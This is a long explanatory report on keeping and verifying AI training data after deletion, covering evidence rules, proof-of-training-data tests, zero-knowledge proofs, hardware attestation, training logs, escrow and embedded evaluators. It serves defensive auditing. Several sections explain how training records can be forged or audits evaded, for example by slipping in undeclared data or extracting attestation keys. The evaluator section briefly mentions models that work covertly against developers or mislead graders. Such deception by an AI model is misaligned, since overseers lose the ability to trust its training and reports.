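A party that offers a document as evidence in a US federal court must show that the document is what the party says it is. Since December 2017, Rules 902(13) and 902(14) of the Federal Rules of Evidence have let parties do this for digital records with a written certificate instead of a technician's testimony. Rule 902(13) covers records that a computer system generated, such as a scanner's log of file hashes, if a qualified person certifies that the system produces accurate results. Rule 902(14) covers copies of digital files. The committee that drafted it explained that a qualified person would ordinarily certify that the copy and the original have the same hash. Under both rules, the party must give the other side notice and a chance to inspect the material before trial.

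Suppose a developer hashed its scans in 2024 and deleted them in 2025, and a contractor's backup was found in 2027. One certificate could establish that the 2024 log came from a reliable system, and another that the backup matches the hashes in that log. If nobody had hashed the scans before they were deleted, an expert could compare the backup only with other, weaker evidence. Rule 1004 allows other evidence of what a lost document contained, unless the party offering that evidence destroyed the original in bad faith.

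The certificates cover only authenticity. If a manifest entry records that the developer bought a book on a certain day, a matching hash doesn't prove that the entry is true, and the opponent can object to it as hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove what it asserts. A developer relying on its own manifest would probably need the hearsay exception for routine business records. Authors using the same manifest against the developer wouldn't need that exception, because a party's own statements aren't hearsay when its opponent offers them.

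### Incomplete lists and other training data

A commitment can't show that the underlying manifest was complete. If a developer left a pirated book off the manifest, an exclusion proof for that book would still be valid, because it shows only that the book isn't listed. Publishing the root early prevents the developer from removing more books once it learns who is suing.

A developer could also commit to an accurate list of a dataset and then train on different data. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* acknowledges that its own design protects the records but does not prove that the training followed them. Linking the commitment to the finished weights requires further evidence from the training run, such as the signed chain of records that Liu and Sharma (2026) propose in *Training Witnesses*.

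### Proposals to require such records

Most of these ideas are still research proposals. Shen and colleagues call for more work on methods that would commit a developer to a dataset before training and then prove publicly that every training step used only that data.

California lawmakers have considered a simpler requirement. *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2026) would make developers of generative AI document the copyrighted works they trained on and answer questions from the owners. According to AGORA's unofficial copy, *California AB 412*, an owner could submit fingerprints of their works, and the developer would have 30 days to assess whether each work was likely to be in its dataset. The developer could refuse fingerprints that did not follow widely accepted industry standards. On August 3, 2026, the bill reached the state Senate's suspense file, where costly bills wait for a decision on funding,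 according to LegiScan's *CA AB412*.

BSA (2026), a trade association for software companies, objects that an owner may identify a work by its copyright registration number alone. The registration gives a title and an author but no text, so the developer has nothing to compare with its data. This is a sound objection to such requests and a good reason to ask owners for fingerprints. But these are of little use if the developer has deleted its data without keeping its own fingerprints. To make the 30-day answer possible after a deletion, the law would have to require developers to compute fingerprints before deleting their data, using the same method as the owners, and keep them.

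## Checking that the recorded data produced the model

A developer can commit to a manifest and still train on other data. To check that the listed data produced the weights, an auditor has to examine the training run. Most ways of doing this repeat part of the training, which requires the text, so a developer that plans to destroy its data has to arrange the checks beforehand.

### From proof-of-learning to proof-of-training-data

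Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed *proof-of-learning* in 2021 for disputes over who owns a model. The person claiming ownership gives a verifier checkpoints and data from the training run, and the verifier repeats the training between a few of the checkpoints to see whether each one leads to the next. The scheme assumes that a thief who has only the finished weights will not use as much computing to forge a history as the owner used to train the model. Other researchers soon defeated early versions with forged histories.

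A developer hiding its data is a more capable opponent than a thief, because it did the real training and can put as many resources as it likes into a false record. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) therefore defines a stricter problem, *proof-of-training-data*. The developer gives the verifier a *training transcript*, which contains the dataset, the order of the data, the code, the settings and a series of checkpoints ending in the finished model. A valid procedure must, with high probability, accept an honest transcript and reject any transcript that names a different dataset, even if the developer used as much computing as is physically feasible to forge it.

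A verification procedure has to rule out two kinds of false transcript. In the first, training on the stated data would not produce the checkpoints. In the second, the checkpoints are consistent with the stated data, but only because the developer built a second dataset that leads to the same weights and reported it in place of the original.

A government that routinely checked records by repeating whole training runs would need as much computing as all the developers it supervised. Even then, the new weights would not exactly match the originals, because chips add numbers in varying order and round differently each time. Choi and colleagues propose tests that need less computing, which they describe as heuristics, not proofs. They acknowledge that a dataset that differs from the true one by only a few items will almost certainly pass.

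### Testing a transcript

The most direct test is to retrain a *segment*, the stretch of training between two checkpoints. The verifier loads the earlier checkpoint, trains it on the batches that the transcript lists next, and compares the result with the later checkpoint. A set of weights is a long list of numbers, so the verifier can treat it as a point in space and measure distances:

error = (distance between the retrained and reported weights) ÷ (average distance the two runs moved from the earlier checkpoint)

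If both runs moved 10 units and ended 0.2 units apart, the error is 2%. To decide how much error to allow, the verifier repeats honest training several times and measures how far apart the results are.

A cheaper test relies on the fact that a model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it. A model's *loss* on a text measures how badly it predicts that text. Choi and colleagues define the memorisation of a text *d* by a checkpoint *W* as

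M(d, W) = average loss of W on held-out texts − loss of W on d

where the held-out texts are similar ones that the developer set aside and did not train on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that their average loss is 3.20 at checkpoint 9 and 3.15 at checkpoint 10. A passage that the transcript places between those checkpoints has a loss of 3.30 at the first and 3.05 at the second. Its memorisation score rises from −0.10 to 0.10. A held-out passage would not rise like this on average. The verifier measures the rise for a random 1% of the passages in every segment and looks for segments where it is missing.

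The verifier can also use these measurements to estimate the most that the developer could have skipped in a segment. The verifier first finds the level that 10% of held-out texts fall below. Skipped passages would behave like held-out texts, so about 10% of them should fall below it too. If only 2% of the passages that the developer claims to have used fall below that level, the developer can have skipped at most 20% of the segment, because 10% of that 20% would account for the full 2%.

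To prevent a developer from inventing a second dataset, Choi and colleagues fix the random choices in advance. The developer computes the seed of the run from the data:

s = H( H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r )

Here H is a hash function, d₁ to dₙ are the items, and r is a short number that the developer chooses so that it can run several experiments on the same data. A public algorithm turns s into the starting weights and the shuffled order. If the developer later removes a pirated book from the dataset, or changes even one character, the seed and the order change, and the checkpoints no longer match them. The rule also stops the developer from choosing starting weights that support a false account of the training.

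The verifier tests the order by comparing passages from a segment with passages from the whole dataset. If the order is wrong, each passage from the segment has an even chance of rising more than the overall median. The chance that 65 or more in a sample of 100 would do so is then about 0.2%, so a result that high would make the verifier fairly sure the order was right.

### What the tests caught on GPT-2 and Pythia

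Choi and colleagues trained the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million weights, on 8.8 billion tokens of web text and saved 18 checkpoints. They also used published checkpoints from Pythia, a family of open models whose developers released the exact order of the training data. The Pythia models they used had between 70 million and one billion weights. On average, memorisation of a segment of training data was highest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on that segment. The effect was clearer in larger models. It faded towards the end of training and was hard to see in the last checkpoints of the smallest Pythia model.

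The tests detected several kinds of forged transcript, including every practical attack published against proof-of-learning by then. They also detected runs in which the team had secretly skipped data. On GPT-2, a 1% sample was enough to distinguish a complete segment from one missing 5% of its text. On the smallest Pythia model, however, the limit on how much data could have been skipped was too loose to be useful.

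The tests that don't involve retraining take about 1.3% as much computing as the original run. The verifier computes losses on four samples per segment, each 1% of the segment's size, and computing a loss takes about a third as much work as training on the same text (4 × 1% ÷ 3). In the GPT-2 run, each retrained segment would add another 5.6% of the original run's computing.

The main weakness is undeclared additions, which the memorisation test can't detect because the verifier can't measure the loss on a text it doesn't know about. Choi and colleagues secretly added computer code amounting to 5% of one GPT-2 segment, and the test didn't detect it. However, the weights had moved unusually far during that segment, and retraining it confirmed the fraud. The segment had about 490 million tokens, so the added code was as long as about 190 novels of 130,000 tokens each. One such novel would have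 been 0.03% of the segment. Choi and colleagues concede that the method cannot yet detect copyright violations, which may involve only a few items.

The seed rule also requires the developer to have the whole dataset, or at least a large instalment of it, before training on it. It therefore doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its data during training by attempting a task. A developer could use the method for the initial training on books and web pages but would need another method for the later stages.

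### How many segments to check

If a share *f* of the segments is false and the verifier retrains *n* of them at random, the chance of catching at least one false segment is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With 1% of segments false and 300 checks, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%. If only one segment in 10,000 is false, 300 checks have a 3% chance of catching one. In a run of 10,000 segments with one false, the verifier would have to retrain 9,500 for a 95% chance of finding it.

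Random checks are therefore good at detecting large-scale fraud. If a developer secretly trained on 200,000 pirated books in shuffled order, it would have falsified nearly every segment, and retraining a handful would probably expose it. But if the dispute is about one novel, finding no fraud in 300 segments is very weak evidence that the developer didn't train on it. The formula also holds only if retraining a false segment always reveals the fraud, which is doubtful when the addition is small compared with the segment. Shorter segments make small additions easier to detect but require saving more checkpoints.

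### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Retraining also requires the developer to show its data to someone. With a *zero-knowledge proof of training*, the developer instead proves that it trained a model correctly on a committed dataset and reveals nothing else about the model or the data (as defined in Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025, *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*).

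The developer first rewrites the training as equations in whole-number arithmetic and commits to every intermediate value. It then proves that the values satisfy the equations. Most of the work in training is multiplying tables of numbers, and each entry in the result is a sum of products. A technique called *sumcheck* lets the developer prove a sum of about a million terms in 20 short rounds. In each round the developer answers a random challenge, and if it started from a false total, it will almost certainly contradict itself. A hash function can supply the challenges, so the proof is a file that anyone can check later without talking to the developer.

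Checking such a proof takes seconds at most, but producing it is very slow. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that training chips are built for short, approximate numbers, while proofs need exact arithmetic on much longer ones. The proof also has to cover every intermediate value. For one fine-tuning step on a model with seven billion weights, these values take up about 2.9 terabytes of memory, so the software has to process one layer at a time.

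| Training step | Time to prove it |
|---|---|
| Small image-recognition network, full training | About 15 minutes |
| Language model with 3 to 13 billion weights, fine-tuning a small add-on | 2 to 4 minutes |
| Language model, fine-tuning with the system in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | 17 to 31 seconds |

The first figure comes from *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) and the others from Xia and colleagues. The systems ran on different hardware, so the times are only roughly comparable. At two to four minutes, a proof takes about 1,000 times as long as the training step itself. A company could prove a 1,000-step fine-tuning job in about three days at the slower rate, or in five to nine hours with *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*. Those times would be tolerable for a medical or legal model trained on sensitive records. But if the ratio of 1,000 held for training from scratch,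 a $1 million run would cost about $1 billion to prove.

Developers can reduce the computation by proving less. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes systems that prove only randomly chosen steps, so the arithmetic above applies to them. It also points out that these proofs usually reveal the training method, which many companies consider a trade secret. Liang and colleagues do not prove training at all. In their system, the developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses some texts, and the developer proves the model's loss on them. The main operations take 41 to 59 seconds to prove for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights. This proof establishes how the model behaves on those texts but not what it was trained on, although an unusually low loss on a novel suggests that the novel was in the training data, as in other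 membership tests on a finished model.

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argued in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that even the largest training runs can feasibly be proved. They quote an earlier estimate that proving such a run would multiply its cost by about 500,000. In their design, the developer commits to the dataset before training and publishes hashes of selected intermediate results during it. A device on the network cables separately records what the machines send each other. The auditor then picks random entries, and the developer proves only those. If 1% of a table's entries were faulty, checking 4,605 of them would almost certainly reveal the fault. They estimate that this would add 2 to 10% to the developer's costs for a model with 405 billion weights, mostly from forcing the chips to round the same way every time.

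The protocol is still a plan. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a proof of concept to take about three years and list 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest is creating a proof for the step in which the model's errors determine how each weight changes. If that turns out to be impractical, they say, the protocol would need rethinking.

### Hardware that signs its own work

A *trusted execution environment* is a sealed-off part of a chip that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. It can also provide *attestation*, in which the chip hashes the program it has loaded, runs it, and signs a statement giving the hashes of the program, the input and the output. The signing key is built into the chip, and the manufacturer vouches for it. For a training run, the chip could sign a statement that a given program read the dataset with a certain Merkle root and produced weights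 with a certain hash. Attestation is far faster than a zero-knowledge proof.

The auditor has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's defences. The developer usually keeps the machine in its own building, so physical attacks are a serious worry. In October 2025, academic researchers described one called TEE.fail, which extracted attestation keys from recent Intel server processors with equipment costing under $1,000. Anyone with such a key can sign statements about training runs that never happened.

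*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that attested hardware could verify training data through hashes, but that this still needs research and development. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that purpose-built chips would take six to ten years to develop and deploy. They also doubt that rival countries would rely on hardware from a few companies. Existing chips might be good enough for a commercial copyright dispute if a third party ran the data centre, because the developer would then have no physical access to them.

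### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma published the most complete working system so far in September 2026. They were mainly concerned about research papers whose experiments nobody can afford to repeat. Their software runs alongside the training program and writes an entry for every *update*, the small change made to the model's weights after each batch.

The first entry contains a random, software-generated number that is used only once, and hashes of the starting weights and the compiled training code. Every later entry contains a hash of the previous one and a signature made with a single-use key. Changing or removing an entry later would break the chain of hashes.

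Before each update, the software records hashes of the batch and short summaries of the weights and of the optimiser state (the running averages that the training algorithm keeps). After the update, it records new summaries, then uses a hash of everything recorded so far to decide whether to check the update. In the main tests, it checked about one update in 100. For a check, the software repeats the update with the recorded batch and compares the result. The developer has to declare its batch before it learns whether a check will follow. It also can't keep restarting until the checks miss a false update, because the verifier counts an abandoned run as a failure.

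Hashing billions of weights at every update would be slow, so Liu and Sharma use a *sketch*, a set of weighted totals. Suppose a row of a model has the weights 2, 5 and 1, and the sketch uses the multipliers 1, 2 and 3. The total is 2 + 10 + 3 = 15. Changing any single weight changes the total, so a cheat must alter at least two weights to keep it at 15, for instance by changing the row to 4, 4 and 1. The real sketch uses random multipliers and many totals per row. With 50 totals, a hidden change would have to alter at least 51 weights in the row. During a check, the software also compares one randomly chosen weight directly, which is more likely to detect a change that affects many weights.

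The record also lets people search for a text. For each batch, the software stores a *rolling hash* of every run of tokens of a fixed length. An author can convert a novel into tokens with the same dictionary, hash every run of that length and look for matches. If there are none, no recorded batch contained a run of that length from the novel. As with hashes of sentences, an imperfect copy can still match in many places. Rolling hashes are easier to forge than SHA-256 hashes, so a developer could create meaningless text that matches a passage it never used. The developer could not hide a passage this way, because the same text always produces the same hash.

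These answers are reliable only if the record is accurate. Each false update has about a 1% chance of being checked, so a developer that falsifies 300 updates has a 95% chance of being caught. If a developer secretly adds a 130,000-token novel, split into 64 training examples that each fall in a different update, the chance of catching it is 47%. Checking a larger share of updates would raise these chances but slow down training.

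Liu and Sharma tested models with between 100 million and two billion weights. By checking 1% of updates, they detected added, removed and substituted data almost every time at levels that other research has found sufficient to corrupt a model. Their method did better than the memorisation test of Choi and colleagues, especially on additions. They also tried to change a finished model's behaviour without changing its sketch, but every attempt detectably changed the sketch. For a model with 2.02 billion weights trained on two processors, the method increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. The largest commercial runs use many thousands of processors, and nobody has published a test at that scale.

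The biggest assumption is that the developer can neither extract secrets from the software that signs the record nor imitate it. The software runs on the developer's own machine, so Liu and Sharma disguise its code. Cryptographers have broken most published techniques for hiding keys in software, including the 2002 design that the paper cites. Liu and Sharma call their protection against tampering with the surrounding Python code "best-effort". A developer facing a billion-dollar claim would have the time and the motive to defeat these measures. Running the signing software inside a trusted execution environment, or on a machine that someone else controls, would make this much harder. Liu and Sharma also describe a version based on cryptographic proofs, which would avoid the assumption but run more slowly.

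Another gap is that the starting weights, which the verifier has, could already contain the effects of undeclared training. Choi and colleagues' seed rule would close this gap for a model trained from scratch. A model fine-tuned from an earlier one would need a record for the earlier model too.

### OVIG and outsourced training

*OVIG*, published in June 2026, is for a customer who pays another company to fine-tune a model. That company may cut corners to save money or plant a hidden behaviour. The customer publishes the dataset and settings, and the company trains the model and commits to checkpoints. A committee then repeats random intervals of the training and compares the *gradients*, the directions in which the batches push the weights.

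The committee needs to know how much honest runs of the same training can differ. OVIG measured these differences across ten types of graphics processor and set a boundary just beyond them. With fixed settings, fewer than 0.5% of honest intervals failed. None of the attacks succeeded, even when the attacker knew the boundary and tried to stay within it. The same attacks got past both proof-of-learning and the memorisation test in at least one setting. A deviation too small to cross OVIG's boundary can still go undetected.

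OVIG also keeps storage and computing overhead low. Saving checkpoints every 2,000 steps instead of every step cut storage by a factor of 1,996, and verification added 14.3% to the computing. That is similar to the overhead of Training Witnesses, although the two papers measured different jobs. The important difference is that Training Witnesses repeats updates during the run, while OVIG repeats them afterwards, so the company must keep the data available until the audit ends. In exchange, the customer only has to trust that most of the committee is honest, rather than trusting hidden software on the company's machine.

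### Which checks work after deletion

These methods all use the tokens in the processed corpus, so pulping the books or deleting the page images doesn't affect them. The table assumes that the developer has deleted the processed corpus too.

| Check | What it needs | After the corpus is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Seed, starting weights and data order | Hash of every item, code, first checkpoint | Still works |
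| Distances between checkpoints | All the checkpoints | Can point to a suspicious segment but not confirm fraud |
| Memorisation test | Checkpoints and a sample of passages | Works for the saved passages |
| Retraining, including OVIG | Checkpoint and every batch in the segment | Works for the saved segments |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The proof, the dataset's root and a hash of the weights | Old proofs remain valid, but nobody can make new ones |
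| Hardware attestation | The signed statement and the maker's public key | Old statements remain valid |
| Training Witnesses | The record, the starting weights and the final weights | The record and text search still work, but nobody can repeat more updates |

Unlike most checks, the seed check needs only hashes. Years after the deletion, an auditor could recompute the seed from the committed list and confirm that it produces the starting weights. This would show that the developer fixed the list before training began, but not that the developer then followed it.

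Many proof systems for large models depend on elliptic-curve cryptography, which a powerful quantum computer could break. A developer should therefore timestamp its proofs and signed records and renew the timestamps, as it would for a commitment.

### Commit, sample, then destroy

To keep retraining possible after a deletion, the developer has to save some complete segments. The choice of segments has to be random and come after the developer has committed to the whole run. If the developer knew the choice earlier, it could train honestly on those segments and cheat on the rest. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a design for checking compliance between parties that distrust each other, also samples at random from records committed beforehand, and it keeps the capture of evidence separate from its evaluation.

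Suppose a developer trains a model with seven billion weights on four trillion tokens and divides the run into 10,000 segments. The procedure could go as follows.

1. Before training, the developer hashes every item in the processed corpus, publishes the Merkle root with a trusted timestamp, and derives the seed from the hashes.
2. At the end of each segment, it publishes a hash covering the batches, the settings and the checkpoints at both ends.
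3. A public source of random numbers then decides whether to keep the segment, with a probability of 3%. If the segment is not chosen, the developer may delete any checkpoint that the next segment doesn't need.
4. An outside auditor retrains the chosen segments, about 300 in all, and compares the results with the published hashes and reported weights.
5. The auditor signs and timestamps a report, including any failures, and a custodian receives the chosen segments with their checkpoints and code.
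6. The developer deletes the rest of the corpus but keeps the list of hashes, the seed and the final weights.

Retraining 300 segments would take 3% of the computing used for the original run. Their text would come to 120 billion tokens, or about 480 gigabytes. The checkpoints would take about 34 terabytes, because each segment needs a starting checkpoint of about 84 gigabytes, including the optimiser state, and another 28 gigabytes for the weights at the end. The draw should happen during training, because if it happened at the end, the developer would have to store all 10,000 starting checkpoints, or 840 terabytes.

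If all 300 segments pass, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the segments were false. An exclusion proof for a pirated novel is then stronger evidence than it would be alone, because the list it relies on closely matches what the developer did. But the novel could still have been in one of the unchecked segments.

The saved sample may be a legal problem. Shuffling spreads each book across the training run, so a novel that was in 64 training examples has an 86% chance of having at least one of them in the sample. The sample contains as much text as about 900,000 novels. If a court or a privacy law requires the developer to erase everything, the auditor must finish retraining before the deletion, and only the signed report will remain. If full erasure isn't required, the custodian needs permission to hold the text and rules about who may use it.

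Keeping the sample lets a second auditor repeat the work if someone doubts the first auditor's result. In ten years, though, the original chips may be unavailable, and newer ones will round numbers differently. The first auditor should therefore run several of the segments on more than one type of chip and record how much the results differ. A later auditor who gets a slightly different answer will need those figures to tell a rounding difference from a false record.

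## Sealed copies and supervised access

An auditor who wants to retrain part of a model, or to read the passages behind a strange behaviour, needs the text itself. A developer could take that text out of use without losing it by placing a sealed copy in *escrow*, where a third party holds it and releases it only on agreed conditions. Software companies have used escrow for decades, and many of its problems would also arise with training data.

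### How software escrow works

A company that runs its payroll on a supplier's program usually gets a working copy but not the *source code*, the text that programmers write and would need to repair the program. To protect the customer, the supplier deposits the source code with an escrow agent. The contract lists the events that allow its release, typically the supplier's bankruptcy or failure to maintain the program. When the customer asks for the code, the agent tells the supplier, which has a short period to object. If the supplier objects, an arbitrator or a court decides whether the agent should release the code.

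Many deposits are unusable. The supplier may send an old version or leave out a password or a tool that the program needs. If nobody tests the deposit, the customer discovers the problem only after the release, when the supplier's programmers may have left. Escrow companies have long reported that most of the deposits they test are incomplete, though they make money from the tests.

Sometimes there is no deposit at all. ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names, had an escrow clause in its contracts with the companies that register them. It had not put the clause into practice when one of these companies, RegisterFly, collapsed in 2007, so ICANN had to go to court to get the customer records.

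A deposit of a training corpus would need to include the text, the manifest, the token dictionary, the code and the seed that fixed the data order. The usual tests of a software deposit have close equivalents for a corpus.

| Test of a software deposit | Equivalent for a training corpus |
|---|---|
| Check the list of files | Hash every item and recompute the published Merkle root |
| Build the program from the source code | Turn the text into tokens with the deposited dictionary |
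| Compare the result with the customer's copy | Rebuild the training batches and compare them with hashes recorded during training |
| Run the program | Retrain a segment from a saved checkpoint |

The third test matters more for a corpus than for software. A program with missing files often won't build, but a model would train without any error on a corpus missing 200,000 books. The agent can detect the gap only by comparing the deposit with a record of the training run. It should do this before the developer deletes its own copy and can no longer replace a bad file.

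The release conditions would also have to change. A payroll customer knows that it depends on the supplier and signs the escrow contract, but an author may not learn for years that a developer copied her book. The contract would therefore have to name a court or regulator that can demand access. It could also allow less to be released, because an author may need only the result of a search, whereas a software customer needs the code to keep its program running.

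### Who could hold the copy

Two proposals from 2023 directly address keeping training data so that it can be checked, though neither would give an outsider a sealed copy of the developer's own corpus. The roles for escrow agents, libraries and regulators in this table extend what they do in other fields.

| Custodian | Who may open the copy | Who pays | If the developer closes | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
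| Developer under a legal hold | The developer, and its opponents through discovery | The developer | A bankruptcy trustee may take control of the data | Existing practice |
| Commercial escrow agent | Whoever the contract names | The developer or the named party | The agent keeps or releases the copy, if someone pays the fees | Analogy |
| National library | Whoever a new law allows | Taxpayers, mostly | The library keeps the copy | Analogy |
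| Regulator | Its inspectors, and courts by order | Taxpayers or a levy on developers | The regulator keeps the copy | Analogy |
| Public data trust | Its trustees and the developers they license | Developers' royalties and public money | The trust keeps what it supplied | 2023 proposal |

A *legal hold* is a company's instruction to its staff to stop deleting material that may be needed in a lawsuit. It is easy to start, but it normally ends when the case does, and it depends on the company complying. During a lawsuit over its app store, Google let employees decide which internal chats to save and deleted the rest after 24 hours. A federal judge found in 2023 that Google had failed in its duty to preserve evidence.

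*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes an ongoing duty to keep records instead of a temporary one. AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, and the developer would keep a training transcript, including the data, to account for each snapshot. Inspectors would receive hashes of the transcript and work with the developer to verify that the training it describes produces the snapshot. Leaving the data with the developer protects trade secrets, but it also means the developer could still delete the data. The design is also meant to catch violations from the past few months, whereas a copyright owner may need the data years later.

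An escrow agent is more independent, but its contract usually lets it end the agreement and return or destroy the deposit if the fees stop. The developer should pay for the whole period in advance, because it will stop paying if it closes.

National libraries last a long time. *Legal deposit* laws require publishers to give them copies of what they publish, and since 2013 the British rules have covered e-books and websites as well as paper. Readers can generally see the digital copies only on library premises, and each library can show an item to just one reader at a time. But a training corpus is not a publication, so lawmakers would have to create a new duty to deposit it. In the United States, the government might also have to pay for the copies. A federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that it could not demand free physical copies of books from Valancourt Books, a small publisher, just because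 Valancourt had published them.

A regulator could rely on an outside party for access to the data instead of storing it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission long required brokers with electronic records to appoint an outside party who could download the records and who promised in writing to hand them over if the broker failed to. Since 2023 brokers have been able to appoint a senior executive instead, which is cheaper, but the executive is not independent of the broker. An AI regulator could adopt the older version of the rule and name the escrow agent as the outside party.

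*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a national trust that would collect text from the web and license it to commercial developers for a share of their revenue. Trustees would manage it for the public, and some of the revenue could fund the trust, making it less dependent on the government. Because the trust would have the data before developers did, it would still have the original if a developer deleted its copy.

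The trust would also have to show that developers used its data and nothing else. Chan and colleagues suggest hiding secret phrases in the text so that a model trained on it would answer certain prompts with a secret key. They are unsure whether any method can do this reliably, and a developer could pass the test by training on the trust's data along with its own. To detect the extra data, Chan and colleagues would use proof-of-learning, the retraining check, though other researchers defeated early versions of it. They also expect data collection and verification to be very expensive.

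### Searching data that stays where it is

Courts can let one side examine data without taking it away. In the authors' case against OpenAI, the two sides agreed in 2024 that the data would be inspected at the company's San Francisco office, on a secured computer with no internet connection. The authors' lawyers and experts could take notes but could not copy the data.

In a different arrangement, OpenAI gave experts for The New York Times and the Daily News two *virtual machines*, simulated computers on which they could search its training data. After more than 150 hours of searching, OpenAI engineers erased the experts' programs and search results from one machine on November 14, 2024. OpenAI recovered most of the files but not the folder structure or the original file names. The publishers told the court that without these, they could not use the recovered results to show where OpenAI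 had used their articles, and that they had lost a week's work. They did not accuse OpenAI of erasing the data deliberately. OpenAI replied that the publishers had requested the change of settings that caused the problem, and it denied that any files were lost.

The publishers could repeat their searches because OpenAI still had the training data. If the company had been about to delete it, the lost results might have been irreplaceable. A neutral host for the machines, or a nightly backup under the publishers' control, would have prevented most of the damage.

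Other systems never show the data to the person asking. OpenSAFELY, a platform for research on English medical records, gives researchers artificial data on which to write their programs. It then runs the programs on the real records, and staff check the results before releasing them. A public log lists the programs. The HathiTrust Research Center used a similar method for copyrighted books. Scholars could install software on a virtual machine or open the books on it. The machine cut off most network access while the books were open, and staff reviewed the output. This service ended when the center closed, although HathiTrust still has the books.

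A custodian could run such a system for training data. An author might submit hashes of her novel's sentences and receive the number of matches, and a safety researcher might ask how many documents describe a model deceiving its developers. Before each search, the system should recompute the Merkle root of the data. If the result matched the root published before training, that would show the system was searching the committed corpus and not a trimmed copy.

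Unlimited searches could reveal the text. Someone who knows five words of a private letter could try every possible sixth word until one matched, then move on to the seventh. With a dictionary of 100,000 words, each step would take at most 100,000 searches, which a computer could send in minutes. The custodian therefore has to limit and log searches. But whoever approves searches can refuse inconvenient ones, so the log should include refusals, and an auditor should be able to appeal them. A researcher who needs to read a passage in context would still need a supervised inspection, because a count doesn't show the surrounding text.

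### What embedded evaluators may see

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving outside evaluators access from inside their companies. Anthropic provided office space and equipment to six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. The six have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in certain categories and decides what belongs in them.

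Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives "training information" as an example of material too commercially sensitive to publish, and says this is why evaluators get deep access. The phrase could mean the text of the corpus or only facts about the training process. METR's first published assessment from inside the company was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which did not require reading the corpus. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the evidence as benchmark scores, internal training metrics and time with researchers, and notes that Anthropic could decline individual requests.

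METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. If an evaluator audited training data on the same terms, the public might learn the conclusion but not which books or websites it was based on.

OpenAI's arrangement includes some training data. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's terms, which offer evaluators "training and evaluation data" according to what each assessment needs. The four organisations get different access.

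| Evaluator | Task | Training material it may see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work covertly against their developers | "Relevant training data", checkpoints and records of changes to training |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints and records of the model's attempts at tasks in that run |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Transcripts from earlier training and test runs |
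| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Model internals |

Most of this material comes from the later stages of training. It could help explain why a model learned to mislead its graders, but it would be of little use for finding a pirated novel among the books and web pages used earlier in training. Apollo Research's access might extend to that earlier text if OpenAI considered it relevant to deception.

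Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its six weeks of access as not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI covers the computing costs but does not pay Transluce. The evaluators can ask to see more, and Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused. An auditor of training data would benefit from the same right to publish refusals, because if the auditor were refused a folder, the public would at least know that the audit did not cover it.

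These evaluators do not take custody of the data, so they can examine only what exists while they are there. Before a deletion, they could still help, for example by hashing the corpus themselves or watching staff copy it for an escrow agent. The rules are new enough that such tasks could still be added. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see, and no settled way to fund them.

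### Copyright and privacy

Copyright law is the most serious obstacle to a sealed copy, because a sealed copy of a book is still a copy, and giving it to a custodian usually means making another. Supporters of escrow can reply that a copy kept as evidence, unlike Anthropic's library of pirated books, does not compete with sales of the book. When Congress wrote fair use into US law in 1976, a committee report gave copying for court proceedings as an example. That example helps once there is a case, but it is less convincing for millions of books kept in case someone sues, so a custodian would be much safer with a law that expressly permits the copy. European law already has a narrow permission of this kind in a 2019 directive, which lets research organisations that lawfully copy works for text mining keep the copies securely to verify their results. Commercial developers may keep copies only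 for as long as the mining requires.

Privacy laws that give people a right to erasure can also apply to a sealed copy. A custodian could encrypt each item with its own key and destroy that key when it had to erase the item. The keys for five million items would take up only 160 megabytes. This would work well for a book or one user's conversations, but badly for a person whose name appears on thousands of web pages, because someone would have to open and search the corpus to find every page.

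### Theft

Attackers also target custodians. In October 2023, attackers stole about 600 gigabytes of data from the British Library, a legal deposit library, and disabled many of its digital services for months. METR (2026) disclosed that thieves stole one of its keys for using public AI models in March 2026, and that attackers probed its systems in May. It believes they reached no sensitive information.

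A sealed copy is easier to protect than a corpus in daily use because it can sit encrypted on tapes with no network connection. The custodian can also divide the decryption key among several parties. Adi Shamir, an Israeli cryptographer, published the standard method in 1979. Suppose the key is 7 and any two of three parties should be able to recover it. The custodian picks a random slope, say 4, draws the line y = 7 + 4x, and gives each party one point on it: (1, 11), (2, 15) or (3, 19). Any two points determine the line, which crosses the vertical axis at 7. One point alone is useless because a line through it can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use the same method with very large numbers.

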